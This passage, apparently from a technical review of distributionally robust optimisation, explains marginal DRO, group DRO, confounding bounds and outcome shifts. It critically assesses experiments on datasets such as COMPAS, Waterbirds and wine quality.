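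Gui and colleagues restrict the shift by assuming that the adversary's weights never decrease along some ordering of the inputs, which makes the density ratio Q(x)/P_X(x) "isotonic". A hospital that expects older patients might require the weights to rise with age, without specifying how steeply.

The worst case over non-decreasing weights is easy to compute. Gui and colleagues prove that it equals the ordinary worst case after replacing the losses with the closest non-decreasing sequence in the least-squares sense. Suppose five patients in order of age have losses of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The closest non-decreasing sequence is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. At α = 40%, the CVaR is 1 for the original losses and 0.5 for the new ones. A direct calculation also gives 0.5, because an adversary whose weights cannot decrease with age does best by putting half the weight on each of the two oldest patients,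 whose losses are 1 and 0.

This averaging works much like the transport plan, but the ordering determines which examples share losses, so there is no smoothness constant to choose. With a single ordering from lowest to highest, the estimation error shrinks at about 1/√n. If the weights must rise with each of d input variables separately, for d of at least 2, the error shrinks at about n^(−1/d), so estimation again becomes harder with many variables.

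The ordering can also come from a rough estimate of how the new population differs from the old one. Gui and colleagues tested this by calibrating prediction intervals for wine quality on white wines and applying them to red wines, aiming to cover 90% of the true ratings. They estimated the density ratio between the two populations from 50 wines of each colour. Intervals computed directly from this estimate covered fewer than 90% of the red wines. A robust method without an ordering produced extremely wide intervals that covered far more than 90%. Using the estimate only to order the wines gave about 90% coverage without excessively wide intervals.

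A wrong ordering can cause the method to underestimate the worst case, but Gui and colleagues show that this can happen only if both the true density ratio and the conditional risk depart from the ordering. They apply the method to models that are already trained, although a learner could train against the same adversary, and the problem would still be convex for convex losses. The greater obstacle for marginal DRO is that choosing an ordering requires knowing roughly which inputs will become more common, which nobody knows when the subpopulation is hidden.

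## What if the relation between inputs and outcomes differs between groups?

The guarantee of marginal DRO depends on the assumption of covariate shift, which means that people with the same input have the same distribution of outcomes regardless of group. An unrecorded cause of the outcome can break this assumption.

Suppose a court records only whether a defendant's offence was theft or assault. In both categories, 20% of defendants have a low income, and 60% of these reoffend, compared with 20% of everyone else. A model that predicts "will not reoffend" for everybody has a conditional risk of 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28 for both offences, so its marginal value is 0.28 at every α. The model errs on 60% of low-income defendants, who make up a fifth of the population, but the marginal value at α = 20% would lead a modeller to conclude that no subpopulation of that size or larger has an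 error rate above 28%.

More data would not reveal the problem, because reweighting the two offences leaves the share of low-income defendants at 20%. If the court recorded income, the marginal value would be 0.60. The joint value is 1, because more than a fifth of all predictions are wrong.

### Groups defined by the label

Many image benchmarks define their groups partly by the outcome. Sagawa and colleagues made one of them, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the training data contain four groups:

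| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that uses only the background misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land. But if the background defines the subpopulations, the model's conditional risk is 56/3,554 = 1.6% on land and 184/1,241 = 14.8% on water, so no reweighting of backgrounds can raise its error rate above 14.8%. Selecting the group of waterbirds on land by label changes the relation between background and outcome, since waterbirds make up 1.6% of all pictures with a land background but 100% of that group.

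The answer is less clear if the input is the whole picture. When the bird is plainly visible, the picture determines the label, so the inputs alone define the group of waterbirds on land. An adversary that can weight pictures freely could then select this group, provided that α is at most 1.2%. An adversary that must give similar pictures similar weights may not be able to, because a waterbird and a landbird in front of the same forest can look much alike. When the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, as with loan defaults, no set of inputs matches a group such as "young applicants who defaulted".

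### Bounding the effect of an unrecorded cause

Duchi and colleagues extend marginal DRO to allow for an unrecorded variable, which we can call U. A subpopulation is now a component of the distribution of pairs (X, U), again with a share of at least α. They call the data at most δ-confounded if, for practically everyone,

|E[loss given X] − E[loss given X and U]| ≤ δ.

In the court example, the conditional risk is 0.28 without income and 0.60 or 0.20 with it, so δ is 0.32.

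This definition limits how wrong the original guarantee can be. The inputs in any permitted subpopulation of pairs form a permitted subpopulation of inputs, and U can add at most δ to its average risk. Therefore

marginal value ≤ worst risk when U can also shift ≤ marginal value + δ.

The upper bound is exact in the court example, where 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.60. But adding the same constant to every predictor's value doesn't change which predictor is best.

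To change the training itself, Duchi and colleagues give the adversary more freedom. In the smoothed method described earlier, the weights of two examples could differ by at most λ times the distance between their inputs. With p = 2, the best weights are proportional to the excess risk, which U can raise or lower by up to δ. The limit therefore becomes

h_i − h_j ≤ λ × distance + 2δ/ε.

In the dual problem, where the learner smooths losses by moving them between neighbours, this adds a second penalty:

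(2δ/(εn²)) × the sum over all pairs of B_ij.

Moving loss between two people now adds a penalty even if their inputs are identical, because they may differ in U. Nobody has to record U, because the formula doesn't contain it.

We can see the effect on the three applicants from the previous section. A and B are nearly identical and have losses of 8 and 0, and C is far from both and has a loss of 6. With η = 3 and λ = 1 as before, the results are:

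| 2δ/ε | Loss moved from A to B | Value of the expression | Weights on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 2.05 | 22%, 18%, 60% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.66 | 32%, 8%, 60% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.17 | 45%, 0%, 55% |
| 1.4 or more | 0 | 3.37 | 62.5%, 0%, 37.5% |

When δ = 0, the method is marginal DRO and attributes most of A's high loss to chance. As δ grows, it increasingly allows for an unrecorded difference between A and B. As δ goes to infinity, no loss moves and the objective becomes the higher-moment version of joint DRO, which in this example already happens at δ = 1.4.

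If δ is large enough, the objective is unlikely to fall far below the true worst case, just as when there is no confounding. We can't tell from the data whether δ is large enough, because U isn't recorded. Duchi and colleagues present the extension as a sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller tries several values of δ. A rough way to find plausible values would be to leave out a recorded attribute and see how much the estimated conditional risks change.

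Duchi and colleagues tested the extension on a variant of their regression with noise on one side, in which the noise is an unrecorded variable with five equally likely values between −1 and 1. Values further from zero mean stronger confounding. They trained models with α = 10% and several values of δ, then fixed the unrecorded variable at each value in turn and estimated the loss on the hardest 5% of inputs. As the confounding grew, models trained with a larger δ tended to have the lower worst-case losses, and ERM and joint DRO did worse.

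The test is demanding because the hardest 5% of the people who share one value are only about 1% of the population. However, Duchi and colleagues say the pattern only roughly matches what they expected, and it comes from one artificial regression. A modeller with real data would also have to choose δ without knowing how strong the confounding is.

### Shifts in the outcomes at each input

A different approach keeps the distribution of inputs fixed and lets the adversary reweight the outcomes at each input. With the usual cap of 1/α on the weights, the worst case is the average over inputs of the CVaR at each input, which Löhr and colleagues rejected for medical use. This approach models a population that stays the same while its behaviour changes, such as an advertiser's existing customers after a sudden economic shock.

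The tail inside each input never exceeds the joint value. Its adversary uses weights that are at most 1/α and average 1 at every input, so they also average 1 overall, and the joint adversary could choose the same weights. Marginal DRO's value is also never above the joint value, as shown earlier, but either of the two can be the larger:

| Losses, with α = 50% | Marginal | Tail inside each input | Joint |
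|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor f from the four-type example | 0.336 | 0.52 | 0.536 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability at every input | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 for a fifth of inputs, always 0 for the rest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For f, the highest half of the losses on type A averages 0.4, because 20% of the predictions are wrong. On each of the other three types it averages 1, because at least half of the predictions are wrong. The average over all types is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. Reweighting inputs has no effect in the second row, where all the variation is in the outcomes, and reweighting outcomes has no effect in the last row, where all the variation is between inputs.

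Using the tail inside each input therefore protects a minority defined by its inputs poorly, because every type keeps its original share of the weight. At α = 50%, this objective gives g a value of 0.547 and so prefers f, whereas marginal DRO prefers g. The objective is also hard to estimate, because the learner needs the upper tail of the losses at each input, not just their average. Löhr and colleagues note that econometricians call estimating this quantity expected shortfall regression.

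Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, derive a milder version from the way that samples become biased. People who distrust health authorities, for instance, may be less likely to answer a survey about vaccines. Recorded attributes may affect the chance of being in the sample by almost any amount. Among people with the same recorded attributes, each person's chance may differ from the average by at most a factor of Γ. The weight of each outcome must then lie between 1/Γ and Γ, and the worst case at an input is

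(1/Γ) × the average loss + (1 − 1/Γ) × the CVaR at level 1/(Γ + 1).

If Γ = 2, this is halfway between the average loss and the average of the highest third of losses.

In one of their examples, an input is 0 or 1, and three quarters of people have a 1. The outcome is 4 or −4 at input 0 and 10 or −10 at input 1, and two thirds of the outcomes at each input are positive. Under squared error, ordinary training predicts 1.33 and 3.33. If people with positive outcomes may be over-represented, both predictions should move towards zero. The next table compares reweighting outcomes at each input with an adversary that can reweight inputs and outcomes together within the same limits:

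| Γ | Outcomes only: predictions at inputs 0 and 1 | Inputs and outcomes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 1.33 and 3.33 | 1.33 and 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 and 2.00 | 1.33 and 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.33 and 1.00 |

The joint adversary concentrates on input 1, where errors are larger, so the prediction at input 0 gets no protection. At Γ = 1.5 the order of the two predictions reverses, although the outcomes at input 1 are 2.5 times those at input 0.

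A predictor that can take any value at each input can minimize the worst-case risk at every input separately. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the best predictor of this kind is the same for nearly any distribution of inputs. A more limited model, such as a linear one, may have to accept more error at some inputs to reduce it at others, so choosing the best one requires knowing the distribution of inputs in the target population.

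Sahoo and colleagues tested their method by training on an online health survey with a low response rate and evaluating on a telephone survey with a higher one. They also tested it on predicting the length of hospital stays under artificial shifts. Their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy in the training and target populations than the joint version did.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, use a similar objective to choose actions such as treatments or advertisements. They let the distribution of outcomes at each input shift by up to a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. They argue that a modeller who has inputs from the new population can measure the input shift and correct for it, so the worst case needs to cover only shifts in the outcomes. This is a good argument when the model moves to a known hospital or market,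 but not when the concern is a hidden subpopulation.

### Borrowing outcomes from other sources

If the data come from several hospitals or regions, the differences between them show how outcomes can vary for the same input. Conditional group DRO, which Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study for classification, uses labelled data from each source and unlabelled inputs from the target population. It assumes that outcomes in the target follow some mixture of the sources' conditional distributions:

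minimise over θ the maximum, over mixtures of the sources, of the average loss when inputs come from the target and outcomes from the mixture.

As in group DRO, the worst mixture for a fixed predictor is always a single source. Suppose a model has these error rates at two hospitals, and 80% of the patients at a third hospital are old:

| | Young patients | Old patients | Share who are old | Average error | Average with the third hospital's patients |
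|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 34% |
| Hospital 2 | 20% | 25% | 50% | 22.5% | 24% |

Group DRO would focus on hospital 2, which has the higher average error. Conditional group DRO would focus on hospital 1, because the model does worst on that hospital's old patients and the third hospital has many old patients. The two methods would focus on the same hospital if all the hospitals had the same distribution of inputs.

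The worst case of 34% holds only if the mixture is the same for every input. If the third hospital's young patients resembled those at hospital 2 and its old patients resembled those at hospital 1, the error rate would be 36%. It could be even higher for a target whose outcomes resemble neither source.

In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues found that conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO or ERM, whatever the proportions of the two sources in the training data. They measured risk with the objective that conditional group DRO optimises, so the comparison favours that method. They also warn that the learned parameters may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, for instance when the sources are very similar, and they construct confidence intervals that remain valid in such cases.

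### Which kind of shift occurs in practice?

The largest body of evidence here concerns tabular data, where each person or event is a row of recorded attributes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census data and traffic records. Most of its shifts are between places, such as training a model in California and using it in Puerto Rico. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in outcomes given inputs accounted for over half of the fall. (Their introduction gives a figure of 80%.)

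They separated the two kinds of shift with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The method reweights both populations towards the inputs they have in common. Any difference in the model's performance between the two reweighted populations must come from the outcomes, and the rest of the fall comes from the inputs. Four cases show the range:

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to outcomes given inputs |
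|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

These results are a reason not to rely on marginal DRO when a model is used in a new place. They are less relevant to minority groups within one population, for which Liu and colleagues report more favourable evidence. In five datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending, they trained a model on the largest group defined by race and sex and tested it on the smallest. Its error rate was only slightly above the lowest achievable for that group. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the relation between inputs and outcomes is largely the same across such groups.

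That conclusion is too strong for marginal DRO. Suppose that among applicants with identical forms, 10% default in one group and 40% in another. "Repay" is the best guess for both groups, so a model trained on the first does as well as possible on the second. But the conditional risk is four times as high in the second group, and marginal DRO's guarantee fails if the forms don't show which group an applicant belongs to.

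The kind of shift also depends on which attributes the data include. When Liu and colleagues added a measure of English proficiency to the income model, the fall in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent difference in the relation between inputs and outcomes was due to a difference in English proficiency, which the inputs had omitted. Including such an attribute makes the assumption behind marginal DRO more plausible.

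In image data, the inputs shift more often than the relation between inputs and outcomes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to consistent human labels, and attributes changes in that relation in tabular data to missing variables and hidden causes. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared two models for tabular data on nine datasets from WhyShift and a similar benchmark. Both models were less accurate where the relation changed than where only the inputs did, although some of the difference may be due to some datasets being harder than others.

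Measuring the two kinds of shift is difficult if the populations barely overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of a change in outcomes given inputs fails for inputs that occur in only one population, and proposes one that avoids this. The problem can arise between California and Puerto Rico, but not for a subpopulation of the training distribution, because all of the subpopulation's inputs also occur in the training distribution.

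## Did it help minority groups in experiments with simple models?

Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO on simulated data and three real datasets. It had lower worst-case losses than ERM and joint DRO in the simulations and on two of the real datasets. Only the third, on reoffending, contains demographic groups. The gains were small on that dataset, and the group with the highest error did not benefit.

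All the models in these experiments are simple enough for the training problem to be convex. The main results use the higher-moment version of marginal DRO with p = 2. This method is the same as ERM when the smoothness limit L is zero and approaches joint DRO as L becomes very large.

| Data | Model | α in training | Choice of L | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated minority | Linear | 30% | Held-out inputs with 100 outcomes each | Average loss on the hardest inputs |
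| Word similarity | Quadratic | 30% | Held-out word pairs with several ratings each | Distance from the average rating on the hardest pairs |
| Wine quality | Linear | 15% | Results for a wide range of values | Average of the highest individual losses |
| Reoffending | Linear | 40% | Results for two values | Error rate on the worse side of seven splits |

### Simulated minorities

The simulations used the earlier regression with noise on one side. With about 500 examples or more, marginal DRO had lower losses than ERM and joint DRO on the hardest 5% of inputs. With 50 input variables, this took just over 1,000 examples. Duchi and colleagues report joint DRO ahead in only one setting, which had 100 examples and many input variables.

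The tuning favoured marginal DRO. The experiment used 100,000 held-out outcomes to choose L for a model trained on 500 examples. ERM has no such setting, so it didn't benefit from the extra data. A rough choice of L might have been enough, though, since marginal DRO beat joint DRO across a wide range of values.

When α was set to twice the minority's true share, marginal DRO's loss was at most 1.2 times that of an "oracle" model, which minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses. Duchi and colleagues report much higher tail losses for ERM and joint DRO.

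These results don't fit the regression as the paper describes it. With one input, the oracle would have a slope of 0.63 and an average loss of 1.36 on the hardest 5% of inputs. ERM would have a slope of 0.66 and a loss of 1.38, so with enough data it would come within 2% of the oracle. The simulation probably used different settings, such as less noise. Marginal DRO still has an advantage in the regression as described, though being close to this oracle is poor evidence of it. The slope that minimises the marginal value at α = 15% is 0.38, which gives a loss of 1.15 on the hardest 5%.

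### Word similarity

The WS353 dataset contains pairs of words, each with 13 human ratings of their similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. It suits marginal DRO unusually well because the labels are human judgements of the input, which makes covariate shift a reasonable assumption, and because the repeated ratings allow a direct estimate of the worst-case loss.

Duchi and colleagues represented each word by a vector from GloVe, an existing collection that turns words into lists of numbers. The input X is the difference between the two vectors, and the model predicts a rating with the formula

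prediction = XᵀΘX + c,

where the matrix Θ and the number c are the parameters. Swapping the two words reverses the sign of X but leaves the prediction unchanged.

Each of the 1,989 individual ratings was a separate training example, even when several concerned the same pair. The loss was the absolute difference between the prediction and the rating. All methods used the same ridge penalty, which discourages large parameters, at the strength that worked best for ERM. The researchers tested each prediction against the pair's average rating, so disagreement between annotators did not count against a model.

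Every method had low average error, but ERM's predictions were close to random on the worst 5% or so of the test set. Joint DRO cut the error there by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further.

The improvement in the tail is large, but it comes from very few examples. In an earlier version of the paper, Duchi and colleagues report a test set of 246 averaged ratings, and 5% of that is about 12 word pairs. The 1,989 training ratings probably cover only 153 pairs, since 1,989 is 13 × 153. Even with 50-entry word vectors, Θ would have 2,500 entries, so ERM may have failed on some pairs because it overfitted. In that case, a stronger ridge penalty might have achieved part of the same improvement. The experiment shows that marginal DRO can reduce errors on hard inputs, but it doesn't test whether the method helps minority groups of people, because the hard inputs were a few word pairs.

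### From red wine to white

In the wine experiment, Duchi and colleagues trained linear models on 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines. Each example lists a wine's chemical properties and a quality score from human tasters. Marginal DRO's guarantee does not apply to the white wines, because they are not a subpopulation of the red ones and their chemistry is probably different.

The researchers could not estimate conditional risks on the test set because it did not have several scores for the same wine. They instead used the joint value among the white wines, which can't separate a wine the model predicts badly from one that happened to get an unusual score.

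Marginal DRO did better than ERM and joint DRO at every size of worst-case group. The improvement held for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300, so it doesn't depend on careful tuning. Marginal DRO did better even on the type of loss that joint DRO minimises in training.

Marginal DRO also lowered the average loss over all white wines. It normally gives up some average performance to protect the hardest fraction, so improving both suggests that it learned a relation between chemistry and quality that transfers better from red wine to white. That is useful, but it isn't evidence about whether the method protects a minority within the training population. The experiment also tested only one shift between two kinds of wine, and another pair of populations could give a different result.

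### Predicting reoffending

Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, using all the features, including demographic ones. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

The data contain ten binary attributes, and seven had enough people with and without the attribute for a reasonable estimate of the error. For each attribute, the researchers split the test set into these two groups and recorded the higher of the two error rates. In the next table, the ERM column gives this rate as a percentage, and the other columns give the change from ERM in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

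| Attribute | ERM | Joint DRO, p = 2 | Joint DRO, p = 1 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.01 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 1.1 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 ± 0.9 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 ± 1.1 | −2.6 ± 1.1 |
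| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 ± 0.8 | −1.9 ± 0.8 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 ± 0.7 | −1.8 ± 0.7 |

Joint DRO with p = 2 had an error of between 46% and 49% on the worse side of every attribute, barely better than random guessing. Zhai and colleagues also found joint DRO less accurate than ERM on COMPAS, using a small neural network instead of a linear model.

Marginal DRO with L = 0.001 lowered the error for six of the seven attributes, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The exception is the split between young people and everyone else, where the error rose slightly with L = 0.001 and by 1.4 points with L = 0.01. ERM's error was about seven points higher in this split than in any other, so a method for protecting the worst-off group should help most there.

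The paper's text reports that the largest reduction, of 3%, occurred "in the young vs. old demographic split", but the largest reduction in the table is 2.6 points, for "other race". In the table, results for old people improve by at most 1.1 points, and results for young people do not improve.

### What the earlier table adds

A possible explanation is in the earlier version of the paper, which contains the same sentence and a longer table. There Duchi and colleagues reported five values of L:

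| L | Change for the young split | Changes for the other six splits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.7 | +7.1 to +10.1 |
| 50 | +0.1 | +3.1 to +4.3 |
| 10 | −2.2 | −0.2 to +1.0 |
| 0.01 | +1.4 | −2.3 to −0.8 |
| 0.001 | +0.3 | −2.6 to −1.1 |

With L = 10, the error on the young split fell by 2.2 points, with an interval of ± 1.3, while the other errors hardly changed. Marginal DRO should produce this pattern, and the sentence about a 3% reduction may refer to this result. The later version omits this row and those for L = 50 and L = 100, and keeps the two values of L that did best on the other six splits.

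The longer table also shows that marginal DRO's performance depends heavily on L. At L = 100, it does nearly as badly as joint DRO, as the theory predicts for large values. A modeller would have to choose a good L without seeing the test results, and the paper does not explain how to do this for COMPAS. If the researchers chose the two published values after comparing test errors, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

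The gains at L = 0.001 are also puzzling. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers vary the ratio L/ε. If L in this table is the same ratio, the adversary could barely vary its weights. They average 1, and with α = 40% the weights of two people could differ by at most 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025 for each unit of distance between their records. Training with nearly equal weights is almost the same as ERM, so the two methods should produce almost identical classifiers. A difference of up to 2.6 points would then need another explanation, such as a difference in how the two optimisations ran.

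### How strong is the evidence on reoffending?

At L = 0.001, all six improvements are larger than their error intervals, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in how the researchers split the data. But the 100 splits reuse the same people, so the intervals probably understate how much the result would vary with a new set of defendants.

The six improvements are also not independent of one another. ERM's error in these splits is between 37.5% and 37.9%, probably because the worse sides contain many of the same people. When a split separates a small group such as "other race" from everyone else, nearly everyone is on the larger side. A small rise in overall accuracy would reduce the error in most of these columns without any special protection for minorities.

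ERM may have been a weak baseline, too. Zhai and colleagues trained a neural network with ERM, and its error rate was about 31% in its worst group. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies prepared the data differently and used different groups. Still, the gap of about six points is more than twice marginal DRO's largest gain, which suggests that choosing a better model could matter more than changing the objective.

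The experiment doesn't compare marginal DRO with group DRO, although the dataset records all seven attributes and the classifiers use them as inputs. Group DRO could, for example, have treated young people and everyone else as separate groups. The comparison would have shown how much protection a learner loses by not using the group labels, which a modeller who could collect them needs to know. Without it, the experiment shows only that marginal DRO is much safer than joint DRO on these data and perhaps slightly better than ERM.

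The error rate is a limited measure of harm here because it gives equal weight to wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend and wrongly predicting that they won't. Two groups can have the same error rate even if nearly all the mistakes in one of them are wrong predictions of reoffending, so equal error rates would not settle whether the classifier is fair.

### Later comparisons

As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. One obstacle was computing time, since the transport plan for the 1,989 word ratings alone has about four million variables.

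Computing time is now a much smaller obstacle. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software library that includes marginal DRO for linear and kernel models. On 1,000 examples, the library takes 0.14 seconds, compared with about 41 seconds for the paper's baseline implementation of the method. On 10,000 examples, it takes 2.7 seconds, compared with more than two hours.

Most of the saving comes from an approximation. The library records only the total loss that leaves and enters each example, rather than the amount that moves between each pair, and sets the penalty from the distances between near neighbours. The number of variables then grows in proportion to the number of examples instead of its square.

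The paper reports running times but no accuracy results for marginal DRO, so it doesn't show whether the approximation protects the hardest fraction as well as the original. Namkoong, one of the three inventors of marginal DRO, co-wrote the paper, so accuracy results would not have been an independent test anyway. The library makes an independent test practical for others.

Other comparisons of robust methods on tabular data omit marginal DRO. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) also tries to protect groups without using their labels, but it compares against the earlier DRO method by Hashimoto and colleagues. It scored models on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, by how well they rank people with high incomes above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary training scored 0.898, and two versions of the DRO method scored 0.874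 and 0.899. In one group, the better version scored 0.933 and ordinary training scored 0.875. So although reweighting individual losses failed on COMPAS, it can help a minority on some datasets, and the result depends heavily on the version used.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares DRO and group DRO with strong standard models, including CatBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees. In predicting unemployment, accuracy in the shifted population was 96.1% for DRO, 95.8% for group DRO and 96.2% for CatBoost. In predicting sepsis, DRO reached 92.5%, the same as an ordinary neural network, and LightGBM reached 92.8%. These are average accuracies, so they could hide gains or losses in a small group, but they show that the robust objectives changed overall performance very little. Marginal DRO has not yet been compared with strong tree-based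 baselines like these.

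## Does the approach carry over to deep networks?

Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO only on models simple enough that the training problem is convex. Applying it to deep networks is difficult for two reasons. First, the smoothing method uses a variable for every pair of examples, which is far too many for a typical image dataset. Second, a deep network can often fit its training data perfectly, in which case every estimated conditional risk is zero and reweighting changes nothing. Later methods keep the idea of a hardest subpopulation but limit the adversary in other ways, and most of them rely on group labels at some stage.

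### Training in small batches

Deep networks normally train on small batches, and a batch of 64 photographs has only about 4,000 pairs. But smoothing needs close neighbours. In CelebA, which has 162,770 photographs, the photograph most similar to a given one has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of being in the same batch, so the method would mostly average the losses of pictures with little in common.

Measuring similarity is also harder. Two photographs of the same bird, one in front of a lake and one in front of a forest, differ in nearly every pixel. A network's internal features (the numbers its later layers compute from the picture) give a better measure, but they change during training, so each picture's neighbours change too.

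Using a few large groups instead of neighbours leaves a subtler problem, an upward bias in the estimated excess loss. The threshold formula takes each group's average loss and counts only the part above η, but a batch gives a noisy version of that average. Suppose a group's losses are 0 or 1 with equal probability and η is 0.5, so the true excess is zero. With four members of the group in a batch, the estimated excess averages about 0.09, because batch averages below η count as zero instead of cancelling those above it.

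Sagawa and colleagues avoid the formula for this reason. Their algorithm for group DRO stores a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary training step, scaled by the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore come to have more effect on training. The running time is within 5% of ordinary training. The algorithm needs a list of groups and works best when the list is short. In the convex case, the bound on its error shrinks like 1/√T over T steps but grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

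### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

In the earlier example, 30% of the applicants with identical forms default, so no predictor can fit all of their outcomes. But if the forms are detailed enough, no two are identical, and a large network can fit the recorded outcome of every applicant in the training data. Every training loss is then zero, and so is the average loss of any subpopulation, however the adversary weights it.

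The true conditional risk may still be high. If the network predicts that each new applicant will have the same outcome as the most similar past applicant, it is wrong 42% of the time, which is the chance that one of the two defaults and the other repays (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

Since losses are never negative, a network with zero training loss is optimal for ERM, group DRO, joint DRO and marginal DRO. Smoothing doesn't change this, because there is no loss to move between neighbours.

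Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem for group DRO in 2019. They trained standard image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language network BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in MultiNLI often contain words such as "never", so the groups are defined by both the correct answer and whether such a word appears.

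With default settings and training to convergence, ERM's accuracy in the worst group was at least 99.9% on the training data of all three datasets. On the test data it was far lower, and group DRO did no better. The researchers then tried two forms of regularisation, meaning restrictions that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. One was a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and the other was to stop training early. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group:

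| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | similar | similar | similar |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | no benefit |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | no benefit |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group in both image datasets. A network that can't fit all the training data will make some errors, and under ERM, errors on 56 waterbirds in front of land hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO gives those errors more weight, but this only helps if the training losses are above zero. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to three points compared with ERM.

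Models still generalised worse to small groups. On Waterbirds, under group DRO with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The correction raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. It would do little for marginal DRO, because the worst subpopulation there normally makes up exactly α of the data, so the added term would be the same for every predictor.

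Sagawa and colleagues tried a possibly simpler method, giving small groups a fixed extra weight by sampling equally from every group. It came close to group DRO on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always reproduces the robust solution. This is not always true for non-convex losses. They constructed a non-convex problem with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while ordinary training has a worst-case loss of 1.0 under any fixed weights.

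Later work suggests that ordinary training often learns adequate features and mainly gets the last layer wrong. Deep feature reweighting keeps a trained network's features and refits only the last layer, on held-out data with equal weight for every group. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's published worst-group accuracies as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

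Held-out data can matter a lot for this step. Wang and colleagues kept their network's features fixed and fitted the last layer twice. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy was 73.8% with the training data and 92.5% with the validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 training examples instead of 56, the gap was under two points. They attribute the difference to the number of minority examples, but the features had already adapted to the training data, which could have the same effect. The result may not hold for every network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists 90.2% on Waterbirds for a version of the method that refits on training data.

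### Topics as subpopulations

Language models largely avoid the problem of zero loss, because even a perfect model can't be certain of the next word. A model can then get worse on one kind of text as it improves on another, unless it is large enough to memorise its training text.

Oren and colleagues trained a language model by minimising the CVaR over ten topics, which is the closest the deep learning work described here comes to marginal DRO. Their method is marginal DRO with Z equal to the topic, since it averages the losses within each topic before taking the hardest fraction. It therefore needs ten averages instead of a variable for every pair of sentences. However, it can't protect a dialect spread evenly over all ten topics, because reweighting topics leaves the dialect's share unchanged.

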